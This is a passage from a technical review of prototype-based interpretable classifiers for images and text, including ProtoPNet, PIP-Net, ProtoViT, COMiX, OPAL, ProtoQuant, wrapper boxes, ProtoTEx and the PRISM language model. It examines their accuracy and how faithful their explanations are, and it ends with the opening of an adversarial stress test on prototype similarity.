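| Red-bellied: head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied: wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied: third part | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
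| Red-cockaded: first part | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded: second part | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded: third part | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

The three comparisons shown in the published example account for 16.929 of the winning species' 32.736 points. Nearly half of the score comes from comparisons the example omits, presumably those with the species' other seven prototypes.

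These numbers also allow a limited test of whether the decision depended on particular prototypes, with the encoder and weights held fixed. Without the head prototype, the red-bellied total falls to 25.067, still well ahead of the rival. Without the head and the wing, it is 20.117. It falls behind only when all three are removed, which lowers it to 15.807. The head contributed more than any other printed part, but the choice between these two species did not depend on it.

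### Training and projection

Nothing in the scoring formula makes a prototype resemble a real bird. The training procedure does that, in three stages.

In the first stage, the encoder and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The objective adds two terms to the classification error. For n training photographs, with Pᵧ the set of prototypes belonging to photograph i's species, they are

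$$\text{Clst} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \in P_{y}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \notin P_{y}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

The clustering term pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, while the separation term pushes all of the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. A plain brown wing shared by a dozen sparrow species would make a poor prototype for any of them, because patches from photographs of the other eleven would be too close to it.

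The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species. After that, comparing an image with the prototype is the same as comparing it with one part of one training photograph.

To show which part of the photograph matches a prototype, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the photograph's size and draws the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle is only an estimate, because a patch's numbers can depend on pixels outside the patch. Stress tests of these networks exploit this dependence.

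Projection could do damage, because it moves the prototypes after the encoder has adapted to them. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage under some simplifying assumptions, including final weights of exactly 1 and 0. Let m′ be the number of prototypes per class, and let δ, between 0 and 1, set how far each prototype may move relative to its distance from the input. Then the correct class loses at most

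$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

points, and no other class gains more than that. A correct prediction is safe if its lead is at least twice Δmax.

The guarantee covers only predictions with a large lead. For every permitted δ, (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must always be more than 13.8 points. The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points over its rival would only just qualify at small δ. For less confident predictions, the evidence has to come from measured accuracy.

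In the third stage, the program refits the final weights while keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. A bird's woodpecker score then depends on how much it resembles woodpeckers, and hardly at all on how little it resembles a cardinal.

### What the constraint costs

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard encoders and compared each version with the plain network, trained on the same cropped and augmented photographs:

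| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

The average loss is under one point, but only because the two oldest encoders improved. Cropping the photographs to a box around the bird, supplied with the dataset, also helps. For uncropped photographs, *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) reprints figures in which ProtoPNet trails the plain network by 3.6 to 4.9 points on the four ResNet and DenseNet encoders. Some of the background presumably interferes when every decision depends on the best-matching patch.

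Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% on cropped birds, close to the 85.1% of a strong ordinary model. This is the best-known result and is higher than any in the table. The three networks alone score 78.0%, 79.2% and 80.2%, so the combination is 4.6 points better than the best of them. On full photographs, combining networks that score 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% gave 80.8%. The combined model is still a sum of similarities to training patches, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it has 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. They do not compare it with a combination of three plain networks, which would probably also beat its members, so the single-network figures are a fairer measure of how the prototype constraint affects accuracy. On Stanford Cars, single ProtoPNets came within 3 points of the plain networks, and a combination of three reached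 91.4%.

So networks can meet the constraint without losing much accuracy, at least on birds and cars. Accuracy doesn't show whether the examples explain anything, because the benchmark scores only the predicted label. If someone replaced every picture in the woodpecker's score sheet with a picture of a duck but left the stored numbers alone, ProtoPNet would be exactly as accurate as before. ProtoAttend had already shown that a network can be accurate while its examples are useless to a reader, when it used examples of one class to stand for another. Finding out whether the pictures help people requires experiments with people.

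### PIP-Net: shared prototypes without stored patches

ProtoPNet's clustering term assumes that pictures of one class share the same parts, which may not be true. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with two classes of drawings: those that contain a sun or a dog, and those that contain neither. A network that pulls all pictures of the first class together could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog, and it would classify well even though the two look nothing alike.

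PIP-Net learns its prototypes before training with class labels begins. The program makes two versions of each picture, altered in ways that a person would regard as harmless, and trains the encoder to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second loss term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of pictures, which stops the encoder from assigning every patch to the same one.

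A prototype in PIP-Net is one output channel of the encoder. At each location, the channels' values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A channel's presence score is its largest value anywhere in the image. A class's total is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. Different classes can use the same prototype, and training drives most of the weights to zero.

PIP-Net's predictions are much easier to read than ProtoPNet's because each one uses far fewer prototypes. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, a newer convolutional network, PIP-Net classified 84.3% of the birds correctly using 495 prototypes. An average prediction used about 10 of them, including 4 for the predicted species, and over 99% of the weights were zero. Nauta and colleagues count 2,000 prototypes per prediction for ProtoPNet, since every prototype contributes a similarity. PIP-Net classified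 88.2% of the cars correctly, with about 9 prototypes per prediction.

PIP-Net can also abstain. When an image contains none of its prototypes, every class scores near zero, whereas a network whose outputs must add up to 100% has no such natural way to show that nothing matched. The team trained PIP-Net on cats and dogs, then set thresholds that accepted 95% of new pet photographs. With those thresholds, it accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

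However, PIP-Net's prototypes are not tied to particular training images, because it has no stored vectors and no projection. To illustrate a prototype, the program searches the photographs after training and shows the ten patches with the highest scores for that channel. It does not use those patches to classify a new bird. So although the score sheet is interpretable by construction, the pictures on it are a post hoc explanation of what each channel detects.

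### ProtoViT: projection with a transformer

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, kept projection, the step that ties prototypes to real cases. They argue that without it prototypes are "just arbitrary learned tensors", and that showing nearby pictures doesn't help because even the nearest one may be far from the prototype. They criticise an earlier model, ProtoPFormer, whose designers left out projection because accuracy fell when they applied it.

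ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares and computes a representation, or token, for each. ProtoPNet's prototypes cover a fixed rectangle, which may include half a wing and some sky. A ProtoViT prototype has up to four sub-parts, each matched to a different token. The program first picks the best-matching pair of sub-part and token, then repeatedly looks for the next pair among neighbouring tokens, so the sub-parts can follow the shape of a bent neck or a spread tail. Training discards sub-parts that don't fit with the rest, and projection replaces the remaining ones with tokens from training photographs.

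With the DeiT-Small encoder, ProtoViT scored 85.4% on cropped bird images and 91.8% on car images, compared with 84.3% and 90.1% for the plain transformer. It also beat the plain network with two other encoders. Ma and colleagues took the plain scores from the ProtoPFormer paper instead of training those networks themselves, so a difference of a point or two may reflect training details. But the results show that a model can keep projection and still be competitive.

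ProtoViT's predictions trace to specific training photographs as strictly as ProtoPNet's do, but it is less certain which part of the photograph mattered. A transformer mixes information from all the squares when it computes each token, and ProtoViT also subtracts a summary of the whole image from every token. The box on the screen marks the token's position, but the token's values come from the entire image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that deep convolutional encoders share it.

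### COMiX: votes from whole photographs

COMiX searches the training set for every prediction instead of storing prototypes. It first finds the training photograph nearest to the input and takes its label as a provisional answer. It then looks up a short list of features, chosen in advance because they carry the most information about that class. For each feature, it finds the training photographs with the closest values, and it predicts the most common label among all the photographs found. In one example, COMiX used eight features to classify a Bombay cat. Seven led to photographs of Bombay cats and the eighth to a boxer dog.

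The encoder is a B-cos network, a type designed so that all its layers together reduce to multiplication by a single matrix for any given input. Each row of the matrix shows how the pixels produced one feature. This traces the decision further back than ProtoPNet does, but it doesn't explain why training led to that matrix.

| Dataset | Plain transformer | Three nearest neighbours | COMiX |
|---|---|---|---|
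| Cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | 90.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 79.6% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 90.7% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 general classes) | 78.9% | 75.2% | 74.3% |

COMiX scores 2 to 5.5 points lower than the plain transformer. Sivaprasad and colleagues' baseline, in the middle column, applies the old nearest-neighbour vote to the B-cos encoder's features, and it beats COMiX on five of the six datasets. On birds the baseline loses only 0.6 points, so most of COMiX's loss there can't come from basing its decisions on training photographs. It seems to come from matching one feature at a time, which allows COMiX to point to a part of the cat and a part of the photograph that resembles it.

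### OPAL and the choice of baseline

Papers on the newest designs report no loss of accuracy. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class five prototypes and fixes them before training. Each prototype is one axis of the output space, so the prototypes of different classes are always at right angles. As in PIP-Net, the channels compete at every location, and the network keeps each channel's highest score across locations. It then predicts the class whose five axes best match these scores. Training takes one stage and needs no clustering or separation terms.

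With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL beat the plain network on all five datasets tested, including birds (85.6% against 84.2%) and cars (90.3% against 87.8%). Across nine encoders and five datasets, it matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points and a worst loss of 1 point. With only one prototype per class, accuracy averaged about a point below the plain network's.

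Weak baselines probably account for some of these gains. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for plain networks of the same types. Its plain ConvNeXt-Tiny gets 88.4% on birds, 4.2 points more than in the OPAL comparison, and its ResNet-50 gets 84.5%, where Carretero and colleagues report 72.6%. In the OPAL experiments, the plain ConvNeXt-Base also did worse on birds than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that the shared training recipe did not suit the plain networks. PIP-Net's 84.3% is about level with the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny in the OPAL comparison, but 4 points below the one in *ProtoQuant*.

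The table gives each model's accuracy on birds, along with the accuracy of the plain classifier reported in the same paper. Comparisons between rows are unreliable because the models use different encoders and the photographs were prepared in different ways.

| Model and encoder | Accuracy | Plain network | Training material in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | One patch per prototype |
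| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | Not given | No stored patches |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 84.3% | Up to four patches per prototype |
| COMiX, B-cos transformer | 74.1% | 79.6% | Features and labels of whole photographs |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% | Vectors fitted to groups of patches |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | No stored patches |

OPAL and PIP-Net do well without storing any training patches, and ProtoViT, which stores them, does about as well. There is little sign here that tracing a decision to actual photographs lowers accuracy. Better encoders seem to account for much of the improvement since ProtoPNet. *Diverse by Design* (September 2026) presents a model with ProtoPNet's DenseNet-161 encoder and the same number of prototypes, which scores 81.57%, only about 1.5 points above the original.

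ProtoQuant comes closest to a strong baseline on bird images. It leaves a trained encoder unchanged and learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors, each fitted to a group of similar training patches. Each vector is therefore close to real patches but not a copy of any one of them. The method also works on ImageNet, where most earlier prototype models did poorly or were never tested. Its accuracy there is 77.9% with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the plain network, and 82.9% with the larger ConvNeXt-Large, compared with 84.1%.

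ProtoQuant's best scores depend on long explanations. In one experiment on birds, it reached 87.76% accuracy with the whole codebook available. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted codes for each species, accuracy fell to 67.21%, apparently because the information that separates one species from another is spread over many codes in a frozen encoder. Further training after the cut brought accuracy back to 86.07%, less than two points below the original score.

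## Accuracy tests of text classifiers and language models built on examples

ProtoQuant leaves a trained image encoder unchanged and alters only the next step. Su and colleagues do much the same for text, but more simply. They train a language model as a classifier, then replace its last layer with a textbook method. The result, which they call a wrapper box, is about the easiest way to base a text classifier's answers on training examples. It is harder to do this for programs that write text, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

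### Wrapper boxes

A wrapper box works as follows:

1. Train a language model on the task in the usual way.
2. Run every training text through it once more. For each text, store the representation from the layer just before the output, averaged over the text's tokens.
3. Fit a simple classifier to the stored representations.
4. For a new text, compute the same average and let the simple classifier decide.

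Su and colleagues tried four simple classifiers. The first takes a vote among the five training texts nearest to the new text. The second, a decision tree, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers in the new text's representation, then gives it the majority label of the training texts in the same leaf. The third, L-means, is a form of k-means clustering that groups the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes and gives each new text the label of the nearest cluster centre. The fourth is a support vector machine.

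They tested these on two tasks. ToxiGen consists of statements written by the language model GPT-3, which people then rated for toxicity. In e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The top row shows the accuracy of three ordinary language models, and the other rows show the change in percentage points after replacing the last layer.

| | Toxic speech: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 | Inference: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
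|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80.85% | 82.77% | 81.38% | 90.28% | 91.75% | 90.85% |
| Five neighbours | +0.75 | +0.95 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −3.99 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| L-means | −0.96 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |
| Support vector machine | −1.38 | −0.86 | −0.21 | +0.44 | +0.40 | −0.04 |

Su and colleagues compared accuracy and three related measures, making 48 comparisons per task. They counted 6 statistically significant differences on toxic speech (7 according to their printed p-values) and 13 on inference. For accuracy alone, no differences were significant on toxic speech and 3 were on inference, all of them losses in accuracy.

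The toxic-speech result is weaker than it looks because the test set has only 940 statements. At that size, two accuracies near 81% must differ by about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, so a real loss of two points would probably go unnoticed. The inference test has 9,824 sentence pairs, enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points. On that test, the support vector machine and the five neighbours are within a point of the ordinary model's accuracy, which is fairly good evidence that the switch lowers accuracy only slightly.

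With DeBERTa, the decision tree is only 0.22 points less accurate than the ordinary model, but the share of toxic statements it catches falls from 73.9% to 61.6%, which would matter to a content moderator. Its accuracy stays close because it also flags fewer harmless statements. Relying on examples probably didn't cause the drop, since a plain logistic regression on the same stored representations also lowered the share of toxic statements caught by almost 10 points.

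The study also covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma), for seven language models in all. On toxic speech, the simple classifiers got 77% to 82% right using these models' representations, while the chat models got 56% to 72% right when asked directly. A program that always answered "benign" would have been more accurate than at least three of the four chat models. The comparison is unfair to the chat models because the simple classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled statements and the chat models from none.

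Simple classifiers sometimes did very badly on the chat models' averaged representations, so Su and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression and passed its output on. In a two-class task, that output amounts to a single number, so a statement's "nearest neighbours" are the training statements with almost the same toxicity score, regardless of what they are about.

### How many examples a reader has to see

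The trade-off between a short, complete explanation and an accurate classifier depends on n, the number of training examples behind a prediction, which differs enormously between the simple classifiers. The toxic-speech training set has 6,980 statements:

| Simple classifier | Training examples behind one prediction | Do they change with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours | 5 | Yes |
| Decision tree with at most eight leaves | At least 872 per leaf on average | Only between leaves |
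| L-means on DeBERTa | 1,800 for "toxic", 5,180 for "benign" | Only with the answer |
| Support vector machine | All the support vectors | No |

Everyone whose comment L-means labelled toxic would get the same 1,800 statements as the explanation. The model reduces the training set to two or three cluster centres. Su and colleagues call these examples, but each is an average that need not match any real text, and they acknowledge elsewhere that it cannot be shown to a user. L-means and the decision tree also do not use training texts when they classify something new. As Su and colleagues note, one could delete the training data after fitting either model and get the same answers. Only the nearest-neighbour version uses stored examples for each prediction.

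With n = 5 neighbours, that version is about as accurate as the alternatives, and Su and colleagues report similar results for one, three, seven and nine. This suggests that a designer could show every example used and lose very little accuracy.

Their own illustrations nevertheless show only one neighbour, and in one case it contradicts the prediction. The input argues that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. People had rated it harmful, but the vote of its five nearest neighbours classified it as benign. The nearest training example makes almost the same argument about society's obligations and is labelled "harmful". A user who saw only this example would reasonably expect the opposite prediction. Su and colleagues suggest showing examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This removes the contradiction, but it also hides that the nearest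 example had the opposite label, which is what someone appealing the decision would most want to know.

Even when all five neighbours are shown, the explanation covers only the wrapper, not the encoder beneath it. But the wrapper makes the actual decision, unlike the stand-in models that Rudin criticises. The researchers also searched for sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, a test that belongs with the other removal experiments.

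### ProtoTEx: training the encoder and prototypes together

A wrapper box uses the encoder's existing notion of similarity. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) instead trained the encoder and the prototypes together. They took the network that Li and colleagues built for handwritten digits, replaced its encoder with BART and kept the two penalties that pull prototypes and training examples towards each other. They also removed the constant term from the last layer, so that all information about the input has to pass through its distances to 20 prototypes.

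The task was to detect propaganda in 21,230 sentences from news articles. Sentences with propaganda share recognisable tricks, such as exaggeration or name-calling, while the others are alike only in lacking them. Das and colleagues therefore gave the propaganda-free class a single prototype and trained it separately from the other 19 prototypes.

F1 combines the share of propaganda a classifier detects with the share of the texts it flags that are propaganda. Averaged over both classes, ProtoTEx's F1 was 0.75, the same as plain BART's, while a nearest-neighbour vote on BART's representations scored 0.67. A simpler version of ProtoTEx without the special prototype or the separate training scored 0.62, but this comparison doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

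The clustering penalties alone did not give useful examples. When Das and colleagues listed the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, the 100 entries included only 17 different sentences. Each prototype was close to real data, as the penalties required, but most were close to the same few sentences. Rescaling the distances raised the number of different sentences to 88. ProtoTEx has no projection step, so these sentences illustrate the prototypes but are not identical to them.

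### PRISM: prototypes for next-token prediction

A language model is a classifier with one class per token. A ProtoPNet-style last layer needs a weight for every pair of prototype and class, so with 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it would need over 800 million weights. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a design that avoids needing so many weights. It was developed at Harvard and at Guide Labs, the company that developed the language model Steerling-8B.

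PRISM keeps the standard transformer and adds prototypes just before the output. Let z be the final representation at the current position in the text, and let p₁ to p_K be the prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. PRISM computes the cosine similarity between z and each prototype, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. It keeps only the k most similar prototypes and sets any negative values to zero:

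$$a_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{z^{\top} p_i}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert p_i \rVert}\right) \text{ for the } k \text{ most similar prototypes, and } a_i = 0 \text{ for the rest.}$$

The active prototypes, weighted by these similarities, give an approximate copy of z. Whatever the copy misses is the residual r:

$$\hat z = \sum_i a_i\, p_i, \qquad r = z - \hat z .$$

An ordinary output matrix W, which the model needs anyway, turns both parts into scores for every token, called logits:

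$$\ell = \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i) + W r .$$

Each prototype has a fixed list of token scores, Wpᵢ, and contributes a fraction aᵢ of those scores. At the largest size tested, the prototypes add 26 million parameters (1.7%) and slow training by less than 3%.

For example, suppose z = (4, 3) and the active prototypes are (3, 0) and (0, 2). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the copy is (2.4, 1.2) and the residual is (1.6, 1.8). For a token whose row of W is (1, 1), the prototypes contribute 2.4 and 1.2 and the residual contributes 3.4, for a total of 7. If the second prototype were instead (0, 4), which points in the same direction, its contribution would double to 2.4 and the residual's would fall to 2.2, but the total would still be 7.

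The residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over, so adding it to the prototypes' contributions always gives z. The logits therefore always equal Wz, as in a model with no prototypes. Ley and Adebayo (2025) state this identity in *PRISM*, an earlier account of the design. Deleting the prototypes from a trained PRISM and sending z straight to W would produce the same text, whereas ProtoPNet or a nearest-neighbour classifier could not make a prediction without its stored examples. PRISM therefore meets the "use in the computation" test only in a weak sense. The breakdown is exact, but so would be a breakdown over any other set of vectors, including random ones.

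What makes this particular breakdown informative is the training, which adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. The reconstruction term penalises the squared length of the residual, so that the prototypes account for as much of z as possible. The two clustering terms are

$$L_{R_1} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{t}\, a_{t,i}, \qquad L_{R_2} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{i}\, a_{t,i},$$

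where t runs over the T token positions in a batch of training text. L_R1 finds the position most similar to each prototype and pulls the two together, so that no prototype drifts away from real text. L_R2 pulls every position towards its most similar prototype. These are the two pulls that Li and colleagues used on digits, with cosine similarity in place of squared distance.

All three terms also change the encoder during training. The output formula imposes no constraint, so any loss of accuracy in PRISM must come from these changes.

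### "Fixed with a little ..."

Ley and colleagues demonstrate PRISM on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, using a model with 124 million parameters, 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time. In one story, a boy called Timmy learns that a broken thing can be "fixed with a little", and the model has to supply the next word. It gives high probability to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Four of the active prototypes account for much of this:

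| Prototype | Pattern | Words it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Stock phrases | bit |
| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Caring repair | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The table shows why such different words compete. "Bit" gets its score from the idiom "a little bit", while "help" gets support from two prototypes, one practical and one social. For prototype 884, the program also retrieves training passages about love, effort and creativity. An ordinary language model doesn't link its word scores to prototypes or training passages in this way.

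But the explanation is incomplete, like ProtoPNet's woodpecker example, because Ley and colleagues merge the other 12 active prototypes and the residual into a single column labelled "Other". The words they list for the four prototypes do not include "glue", the most literal way to fix something, so its support presumably comes from that column.

### What the clustering losses change

Ley and colleagues trained the TinyStories model with different amounts of clustering to see its effect. Coverage is the average similarity between a prototype and the nearest token position in a large sample of held-out text. Word rank is the correct next word's position in the active prototypes' own lists, so a low number means the prototypes are specific.

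| Clustering | Prediction loss | Coverage | Word rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |

Standard clustering raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.987 and increased the loss by only 0.0078. Mild clustering achieved most of this gain with an even smaller increase in loss. In a sentence about a yummy cake, the prototype that contributed most without clustering had the top words "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the top words were "cake", "pastry" and "cakes". Allowing only 8 active prototypes instead of 16 sharpened the prototypes further, to a word rank of 5.3, and again barely increased the loss. At least for simple stories, these results support Rudin's argument that many models predict about equally well and that some of them are easier to understand.

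Ley and colleagues also removed each part of the sum separately. Without the prototypes' contributions, the loss rises by about 8, and the model is close to guessing. Without the residual, it rises by 0.636. They conclude that the prototypes account for most of the model's predictive performance. However, the model with no clustering gives almost the same numbers, 7.9 and 0.61, although its "prototypes" resemble no real text. The test shows that the residual is small, but any good approximation of z would give similar results. The residual is also not negligible, since a rise of 0.636 roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next word.

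Another measurement suggests that a few prototypes are active across a great deal of unrelated text. In the standard model, 73.2% of pairs of token positions share at least one active prototype. This is an improvement on the 93.4% without clustering, but if each position picked its 16 prototypes at random from the 1,024, only about 22% of pairs would share one.

Ley and colleagues tested whether a developer can add prototypes to a finished language model, as with a wrapper box. They took an ordinary TinyStories model, kept its transformer frozen, and trained the prototypes, the output matrix and, in some runs, a small adapter before the prototypes. Prediction did not suffer, and the best of these models had a lower loss (1.227) than the PRISM trained from scratch (1.251). But coverage reached at most 0.473, compared with 0.987 for PRISM. The ordinary model had not been trained to form clusters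 in its representations, so there were few good places to put a prototype. The experiment did not test whether retraining the whole model would close the gap.

### Accuracy up to 1.6 billion parameters

To test larger models, Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary transformers on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They report the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, along with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 16 tokens.

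| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary: score | PRISM: score | Ordinary: perplexity | PRISM: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

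PRISM trails the ordinary model by more than two points in two of the five settings. Guessing would average about 36% on these benchmarks, so a gap of 2.35 points is roughly a sixth of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. The 760-million-parameter PRISM does worse on both measures than the ordinary model with 350 million, so at this scale adding prototypes hurts performance more than halving the model's size. On Nemotron, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach 49.75%, about what the ordinary model had reached with 10 billion.

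Only the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM on FineWeb-Edu matched the ordinary model, and the reason may be tuning. The three smaller models had 8,192 prototypes with up to 256 active at once, too many for anyone to read. The largest had 16,384 prototypes with 32 active, in what Ley and colleagues call a later, stronger run. In December 2025, Ley and Adebayo had reported a perplexity of about 17.1 for a PRISM of this size. The ordinary model's perplexity was already 15.24 then, so it seems that only PRISM was retrained. Better settings may well close the gap elsewhere too, but one tie is weak evidence that the gap disappears with scale, especially since even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

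### Changing the output through prototypes

Because prototypes contribute to the logits by addition, a developer can increase or decrease their contributions. Ley and colleagues froze the largest FineWeb-Edu model and fitted a small controller on each benchmark's training questions to adjust the contributions of active prototypes. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.58% to 43.30%. The same procedure gained only 0.32 points with a sparse autoencoder, a post hoc method that learns a dictionary of features from a finished model.

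People can also inspect each correction. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the model first chose white light. The controller turned down a prototype for colours and turned up two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to heat. The ordinary transformer did not learn from the training questions, so the gain doesn't show that PRISM is more accurate.

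In a second experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to suppress sexual content. They matched the prototypes' top words against a keyword list, which flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and at every step subtracted five times the contributions of those 86. Another language model then scored 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, from 0 (no sexual content) to 2 (substantial). Suppression lowered the average score from 0.668 to 0.154. Of the 555 texts that scored 2 without suppression, 475 scored 0 with it and none scored 2. Writing quality, also scored from 0 to 2, stayed at about 1.0.

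This is a large effect for a simple intervention, but the intervention is imprecise. Some of the flagged prototypes cover sexual health or words such as "woman", "female" and "transgender", and Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives. About 12% of the texts that had scored 0 got a higher score with suppression. A quality of 1 means "understandable but with issues", so quality had little room to fall. In one published example, the text generated with suppression drifts into a muddled discussion of camera settings.

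The experiment also doesn't measure what the 86 prototypes had contributed, because the method subtracts each contribution five times, when subtracting it once would remove it. The method does this even for flagged prototypes that were not among the active ones. Ley and colleagues describe the result as "effectively removing the impact" of part of the training data, but "steering" is a better description, since the data's effect on the encoder remains.

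### From a prototype back to training text

PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that projection would make little sense for language, because each position in the training text has a single observed next token, while the model must represent all the tokens that could plausibly follow. They treat a prototype as the centre of a neighbourhood. In the larger models, coverage lies between 0.94 and 1.00, so some real text is nearly always close to that centre. But the prototypes enter the model's calculation only in a weak sense, and no particular training example enters it at all.

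The program searches the training text and stores the passages that activate each prototype most strongly, to show as examples. Prototype 13218, for instance, favours "1945", "1941", "1944" and other years. One of its passages says that the Great Depression lasted until America entered the Second World War, and breaks off just before the year. The passages are easy to recognise as sentences that end in dates, but they don't show where the model learned a particular date.

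Ley and Adebayo's original attribution method has the same limitation. It divides each active prototype's weight among the passages stored for that prototype, usually equally. Two prompts that activate the same prototype therefore get the same passages for it, whatever else they contain. By their count, over half of the 16,384 prototypes deal with grammar or word forms, and for these almost any English text would serve as the source. The 2026 paper adds a finer score for individual passages and compares it with an established attribution method, but not with retraining.

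The labels may also be inexact. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, names each prototype after seeing its top tokens and some of its passages. Prototype 8630 is labelled "psychological concepts" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", but both passages that Ley and colleagues print for it end in "a sense of", which describes the pattern better.

The layers below the prototypes are as opaque as those of any other transformer. By the time PRISM compares z with "stock phrases" and "caring repair", these layers have processed the story about Timmy and determined which words could come next. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes to them too. For now, the clustering losses shape these layers only indirectly. In the 12-layer TinyStories model, similarity between representations at layer 10 already predicts which positions will share a prototype, with a score of 0.72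 where 0.5 is chance, and the score rises to 0.94 at the output.

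## Stress tests of the resemblance between an input and its prototype

ProtoPNet shows the user part of a photograph beside a prototype, but it computes their similarity by comparing two lists of numbers. The display is useful only if the resulting score agrees with how similar the two images look to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state that two image patches should get a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person. They tested each half of this condition with one experiment.

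### A head on the stomach

To find patches that score as similar but look nothing alike, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the CUB birds, each with a different encoder. They took a correctly classified test photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head that the network had sensibly matched to the bird's head. They then searched for a small change δ to the pixels that would move the match to another part of the bird:

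$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \; \bar g_{\text{target}}(x+\delta) - \bar g_{\text{original}}(x+\delta) .$$

Here ḡ is the prototype's average similarity to the patches in each place. The limit stops any colour value from changing by more than 8 steps out of 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

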